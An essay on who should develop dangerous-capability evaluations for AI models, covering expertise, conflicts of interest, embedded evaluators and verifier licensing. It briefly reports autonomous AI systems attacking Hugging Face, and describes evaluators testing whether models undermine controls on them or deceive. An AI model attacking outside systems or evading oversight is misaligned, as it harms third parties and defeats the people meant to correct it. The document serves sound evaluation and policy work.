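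Power grid failure may be a neglected risk. In Stein and colleagues' figures, the grid has fewer than a third as many cybersecurity auditors as nuclear plants do, although their own source rates a grid failure as more likely and equally catastrophic. Strict rules for nuclear plants explain part of the gap, and the staff numbers are rough. But if staffing followed the size of the risk, the grid would probably have at least as many auditors as nuclear plants.

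The problem is more serious when the scarce skill is more specialised. Practical knowledge gained from years of work on one family of viruses is of limited use for crop diseases, but skill in designing tests transfers more easily. A team that learned to recruit reviewers, write answer keys and check an automated grader while working on flu can use all of those skills on a subject that nobody is worried about.

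Attention can also increase the supply of experts if it lasts long enough for people to train. After a few years, higher salaries and new research groups should attract students who would otherwise have chosen another field. Work on neglected risks suffers most in between, when salaries have risen but the new students haven't graduated. A government could reduce the damage by keeping a small permanent budget for risks that experts consider serious but the public ignores, and by not reassigning the staff it funds whenever a different risk is in the news. Foundations can do the same, and they are freer than ministers to fund work that voters haven't asked for.

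## From expertise to a choice of developer

The organisation that knows the most about a subject can still be the wrong one to write a test on it. Drug companies understand their own medicines best, but regulators don't let them decide alone what counts as evidence that a medicine works. Independence isn't enough either, because an independent institute that knows no virology will write a bad virology test. Thurnherr and colleagues deal with this by first asking who is capable of developing an evaluation, and then which of the capable developers is most suitable.

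### Capable, then suitable

The memo announces nine criteria but lists only eight, four about the risk and four about the method of testing. The last column below matches each criterion to a developer. The memo doesn't make these matches, but most are fairly clear.

| Criterion | What it asks | Who tends to do well |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise in the risk | How rare and specialised is the knowledge? | Specialist non-profits, contracted experts |
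| Sensitive information | Does the work need classified material? | Public bodies |
| Urgency | Is harm near, with no adequate test yet? | Whoever is quickest |
| Incentives | Does the developer want to prevent the harm? | Public bodies |
| Model access | How much access does development take? | AI companies |
| Cost | Who can pay for data, experts and computing? | AI companies, well-funded institutes |
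| Expertise in the method | Who understands elicitation or the model's inner workings? | AI companies, technical evaluators |
| Verifiability | Can others check that the test works? | Any developer that documents its work |

In the memo's examples, a developer's ability to build an evaluation depends on expertise, sensitive information and access to the model. The memo's criteria for choosing among capable developers are which would be fastest or most efficient, and which is independent enough given how important it is to prevent the harm. If a developer's interests differ from the public's, another criterion is whether a public body could tell that the finished test didn't work, and how long that would take.

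Expertise therefore qualifies an organisation to be considered, but doesn't determine which qualified organisation should be chosen. If three organisations all know enough virology to write a good troubleshooting test, the fact that one has the most virologists is no reason to choose it, unless the extra staff would help it finish sooner.

The memo doesn't weight the criteria, so it can't settle a case where the fastest developer is also the least independent. Thurnherr and colleagues accept that their framework is not a detailed procedure for making every decision. They also leave it unclear whether "capable" means capable today or after two years of hiring and practice. An institute without virologists could qualify only under the second meaning.

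### Three examples

The memo's appendix applies the process to three evaluations. The first tests whether a model gives detailed instructions for making advanced biological weapons. Testers try to break the model's safeguards and have close to white-box access, which lets them examine its inner workings. The second is an uplift study of whether a model helps people make such weapons using unclassified information. The third tests whether a model helps with cyberattacks, using black-box access, where testers see only the model's inputs and outputs.

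| Evaluation | Skill specificity | Sensitive information | Special access to the model | Recommended developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for advanced biological weapons | High | Classified | Extensive | Public bodies |
| Uplift from unclassified information | High | Little | Not needed | Funded third parties, perhaps also AI companies |
| Cyber misuse | Medium | Some | Not needed | Funded third parties, perhaps also AI companies |

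The memo's choice of developer depends on classified information and model access, not on the rarity of the expertise or the scale of the possible harm. Skill specificity is high for both biological evaluations, but the memo recommends that governments develop one and outsiders the other. It is lower for the cyber evaluation, which gets the same recommendation as the uplift study. The memo rates the possible harm as high in all three cases, so harm can't explain the different recommendations.

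The recommendation to fund several third parties for the uplift study is based partly on uncertainty about how a model could help with a biological weapon. There are many possible ways, and several teams working separately are more likely to think of the important ones. Under the memo's proposal, governments could also require AI companies to write tests, provided others can verify them.

Two of the memo's assumptions look optimistic. One is that public bodies are capable of the first evaluation, which requires extensive access to a model, but the British institute has no legal power to demand any access. The other is that an uplift study will be fairly cheap to develop because the technical work is limited. Designing one may be cheap, but a small non-profit might be able to design a study like the Massachusetts laboratory trial and not be able to run it.

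### Putting the risk first

Thurnherr and colleagues adapted their process from Stein and colleagues, who ask the questions in a different order. Stein and colleagues start with what they call criticality, which covers how severe and uncertain the risk is, how much it costs to verify a company's claims, and how sensitive the information is. If criticality is high, the auditor has to be independent, meaning a public body or someone a public body appoints. They then ask about efficiency, meaning who has the staff, competence and access, or could build them. Finally, they pick auditors who fit both answers.

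The order in which a government considers expertise and severity can change which developer it chooses. Suppose it wants a test of a severe biological risk and its institute has no virologists. If it first asks who is capable today, it rules out the institute and gives the job to a company or a non-profit before considering how bad the harm could be. If it starts with severity, it concludes that the developer must be independent, and it hires or appoints the virologists its institute lacks.

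For the most dangerous risks, it is better to consider severity before expertise when choosing a developer. A government can fix a shortage of virologists with money and time, but a company will always have an interest in its own product. For a routine test of a well-understood risk, it makes sense to start with whoever can do the work.

Stein and colleagues' logic gives less guidance on who should develop tests, because they expect that every type of auditor might help. In their nuclear example, public bodies, private auditors and the plants themselves all help develop cybersecurity audits, but only public bodies judge the results. A government can therefore write a test with a company without letting the company decide what the score means.

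### The case for each developer

AI companies can test a model before anyone outside knows it exists. In 2026, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. A company's own staff are already present during training and can write tests to run then. Companies also stand to gain the most from advanced models, so it is fair that they pay for much of the testing. The case for companies writing the tests is strongest when their staff are the domain experts, as in tests of whether a model can speed up AI research.

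The best argument for having public bodies develop risk evaluations is accountability, more than knowledge. Anyone who writes a risk evaluation has to decide what is dangerous enough to test and how high a score is too high. Most of the people who would suffer from an epidemic are not the AI company's customers and have no say in its decisions. A government is accountable to them, at least indirectly. It can also use secret information that private developers are not allowed to see.

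Independent organisations make the evaluation system more resilient. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that a public institute could become a "single point of failure" if its budget falls, whereas a group of evaluators with different funders would carry on. They add that government agencies tend to avoid risks with taxpayers' money, while start-ups can try unproven methods. If two independent teams write tests on the same subject and only one finds a model alarming, both learn something neither would have found alone.

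A government can also increase the number of capable independent evaluators. The memo suggests that public bodies accredit evaluators, accept some of their legal liability while the field is new, and negotiate access to models on their behalf. Negotiated access would make evaluators less dependent on contracts with the companies they test. Stein and colleagues point out that evaluators can develop many tests on models that anyone can download and then run those tests on closed models, so a newcomer can start without a company's permission.

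Joint teams are attractive because no single organisation has everything a difficult test needs. For the most intensive tests, Stein and colleagues suggest a team of government officials, government-appointed experts and senior people from the AI company. But joint teams are harder to coordinate, and when a test misses something, each partner can say that the others were responsible for that part. The partners therefore need to agree, before the work starts, which member has the final say over each decision.

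### Conflicts of interest

Some of the best evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors comes from Gujarat, India. The state required its most polluting plants to have private auditors measure their emissions, and each plant hired its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants, conducted with the state regulator.

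They left 240 plants, chosen at random, under the old system. For the other 233, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to wrongly report that a plant complied. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

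This is strong evidence that how auditors are hired and paid can change what they report. It applies most directly to third-party evaluators, because the Gujarat auditors were outsiders who wanted to be hired again. A company that tests its own model has at least as much reason to be lenient. However, the experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether random assignment, central payment or repeat checks helped most.

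The Gujarat example applies less well to writing tests than to conducting audits, because the auditors didn't choose the pollution limit or decide which gases to measure. A test developer makes such decisions, and can make a test easy to pass without writing anything false. Suppose a model answers 30 of 50 troubleshooting questions correctly, or 60 per cent, which is above the company's 55 per cent threshold for concern. If the company drops ten questions that the model gets right, perhaps because they seem repetitive, the score falls to 20 out of 40, or 50 per cent. A second team could check every remaining answer and find no errors.

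Leniency is therefore harder to detect in a written test than in a smoke reading. It is also harder to prove, since there are often honest reasons for dropping a question. But unlike a smoke reading, a test is something others can examine for years afterwards. If the developer keeps the rejected questions and the reasons for rejecting them, a reviewer can see whether the model did unusually well on those questions.

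AI companies also differ from the Gujarat plants in what they stand to lose. The regulator could punish a plant that broke the limit, while in most places a high score on a dangerous-capability test breaks no law. The company may have to delay a release or add safeguards, which is expensive, but it may also want to avoid a disaster. OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, which makes its model look more dangerous and doesn't fit the idea that companies always write easy tests.

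Central payment would be the easiest of the Gujarat reforms to copy. Random assignment works when many auditors can do the same job, but only a few groups know how to design a virology test. A rough equivalent of repeat measurement is to have a second team write its own questions on the same subject and compare the results. A public body could also train a harmless model to be good at the skill being tested and see whether the company's test detects that skill, which would help answer the memo's question of whether others can verify a test.

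### Evaluators inside the companies

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested a model shortly before its release. OpenAI describes this testing as open-ended, with outside teams applying their own methods. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's.

Anthropic began with Accenture, a large consultancy. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists Accenture's tasks as attacking models to find weaknesses, testing safeguards and assessing alignment, which is whether models pursue the aims their developers intended. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture, although it thinks pooled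 or government funding would be better. Unlike a small non-profit, Accenture is big enough to survive losing one customer. But it earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so it has some interest in new models reaching the market.

In October, six people from METR started work in Anthropic's offices. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that they publish their own conclusions and that Anthropic can't block them. But the company can require them to remove some sensitive details, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

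In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence. Readers can't check much of the reasoning behind those conclusions, so they have to rely on METR's reputation.

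OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit research laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. OpenAI had already set out what it wanted assessors to examine, in four areas and seven principles, including time for the company to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

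Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether models try to undermine the controls on them and whether anyone would notice. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI confirms it or they establish it independently, but they can reveal that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes these terms and thinks the four organisations are good choices. But he points out that Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which makes its role look more like contract work than outside scrutiny.

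The strictest published terms are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which describes a six-week project, starting in early December, for which Transluce accepts no payment. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for further access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce says the access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

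Outside researchers have made the same complaint. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

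Under these arrangements, outsiders check tests more than they write them. Transluce will review how well OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations detect deception and manipulation, which is close to the memo's concept of verifiability. If outsiders can do this well, that strengthens the case for letting companies write tests, because a company would know that a lenient test might be exposed. Critics fairly point out that the company still decides which tests the outsiders see.

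Anthropic's requirements also show that the companies are looking for expertise in evaluation methods. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic asks that evaluators hold no shares in the company and know how to assess advanced models, including how such tests can go wrong. None of OpenAI's four assessors specialises in biology, and of Anthropic's named evaluators only SecureBio does. Evaluators who spend months inside a company will learn a great deal about its models, but they will not learn virology.

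Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluators could also achieve very little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Neither company has promised to delay a release if an evaluator objects.

### Licensing independent verifiers

American lawmakers have taken a different approach, under which governments would license independent verification organisations. These expert bodies would assess whether AI systems meet set requirements. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, published in November 2026, surveys the laws and proposes how such bodies should work.

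A California law passed in September 2026 lets organisations earn official status by showing expertise, independence and documented methods, but it doesn't require any AI company to use them. Connecticut is trying out up to five such bodies. Illinois requires the largest AI developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 would require an assessment every six months by organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce.

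The November paper suggests several ways to stop companies from controlling the process. The verifier would write down its questions, methods and the evidence it needs before testing began. If the company refused to provide something, a neutral authority would decide. The verifier could also conclude that it had too little evidence to judge, so a company would gain nothing by withholding information. If a company disputed a finding, a second verifier uninvolved in the original work would review it, paid for by a common fund. The common fund and second review resemble the central payment and repeat measurements in Gujarat.

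Licensing alone would not settle who develops evaluations. A verifier checks whether a system meets requirements, but someone still has to write the tests for this. The paper argues that verifiers shouldn't decide which risks deserve regulation or certify their own methods. If lawmakers follow that advice, other bodies would have to write the tests, or at least approve them.

The paper also criticises these laws for focusing on catastrophes. It reports that a draft bill from Anthropic would have governments intervene only when there is an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It proposes building verifiers that also examine ordinary uses, such as software that screens job applicants. This would increase the demand for many kinds of domain expertise, since someone who can assess a biological risk may know nothing about hiring.

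Many qualified evaluators share social circles and opinions with the staff of AI companies. The paper warns that this may produce a "monoculture" in which everybody overlooks the same problems. Licences could make this worse if lawmakers award them based on past work, which only existing evaluators have. The paper recommends proficiency tests like those forensic laboratories take, which would let newcomers prove their skill without a list of previous clients.

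### What happens when the expert always gets the job

Every method described so far is for choosing the developer of a single evaluation, which makes it easy to overlook how the choice affects future expertise. People learn to write evaluations mainly by writing them, so if each job goes to whoever is best today, they keep improving while others get little practice.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a company takes 10 weeks to develop a sound test and a public institute takes 20. Each test a team develops alone cuts its time for the next one by a fifth, to a minimum of 8 weeks. The government needs six tests, one after another. It can give them all to the company or all to the institute, or it can have the company lead a joint team that includes the institute's staff. Joint work takes two weeks longer than the company would take alone. The institute's staff learn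 half as much from it as from working alone, so each joint test cuts the institute's own time by a tenth.

| | Company always | Institute always | Joint team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 10 weeks | 20 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Test 2 | 8 | 16 | 10 |
| Test 3 | 8 | 12.8 | 10 |
| Test 4 | 8 | 10.2 | 10 |
| Test 5 | 8 | 8.2 | 10 |
| Test 6 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Total for six tests | 50 | 75.2 | 62 |
| Time the institute would need alone for a seventh | 20 | 8 | 10.6 |

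If only speed on the next test matters, the company is the right choice every time. But after the company has written six tests, the institute is still as slow as it was at the start. If the government then needs a test that the company shouldn't write, perhaps because it concerns an accident involving the company's own model, it has to wait 20 weeks. Giving every test to the institute solves this but adds about 25 weeks of delay, most of it in the first three tests. The joint team adds 12 weeks and leaves the institute able to write a test in about 11.

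The numbers are made up, and the result depends on how much the institute learns from joint work and whether its staff stay. If staff only attend meetings and each test cuts their time by 2 per cent, they would still need almost 18 weeks for the seventh test, and the government would have spent 12 weeks to save little more than two. This is a danger because most of the practical skill from the American chemistry benchmark seems to have stayed with Scale AI. If the institute worked alone but everyone left after every second test, and their replacements started from nothing, it would never complete a test in less than 16 weeks.

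Stein and colleagues advise AI institutes to build expertise by doing audits, and they ask who can build competence as well as who already has it. The memo also mentions building expertise over time, but its sorting process has no step that considers what a developer would learn from the job.

The main objection is that urgent risks can't wait for an institute to learn. Suppose a company will release a model in 12 weeks, nobody has a test for a dangerous ability it may have, and the institute's test would arrive eight weeks after the release. People could be hurt in the meantime. The memo agrees that when harm is near and no adequate test exists, the job should go to the quickest developer.

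It adds, however, that a combination of developers could be the quickest option. The joint team in the example finishes in 12 weeks, just in time, and the institute also learns something. When the partners have different skills, a joint team might be faster than the company alone, because the company wouldn't have to recruit virologists that the institute already employs.

This reply doesn't work for every emergency. If the release were 11 weeks away, only the company could finish the test in time. The government should then let the company develop it, on condition that it hands over its rejected questions and expert reviews, and have the institute develop the second version. This could easily become routine, though, because AI companies release models so often that there is nearly always an urgent test to write. An institute that waits for a quiet period may never get any practice. It would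 do better to reserve some less urgent subjects for itself from the start, and to develop those tests on models that anyone can download.

Joint development also brings back the conflict of interest, because the company helps write a test of its own model. The partners can limit this by dividing the work according to expertise. The company's engineers handle elicitation, where they have the most to teach. The institute and outside virologists choose the subjects, write the answer key and set the threshold for concern, the parts a company could most easily skew in its own favour. The institute should also write some questions that the company never sees.
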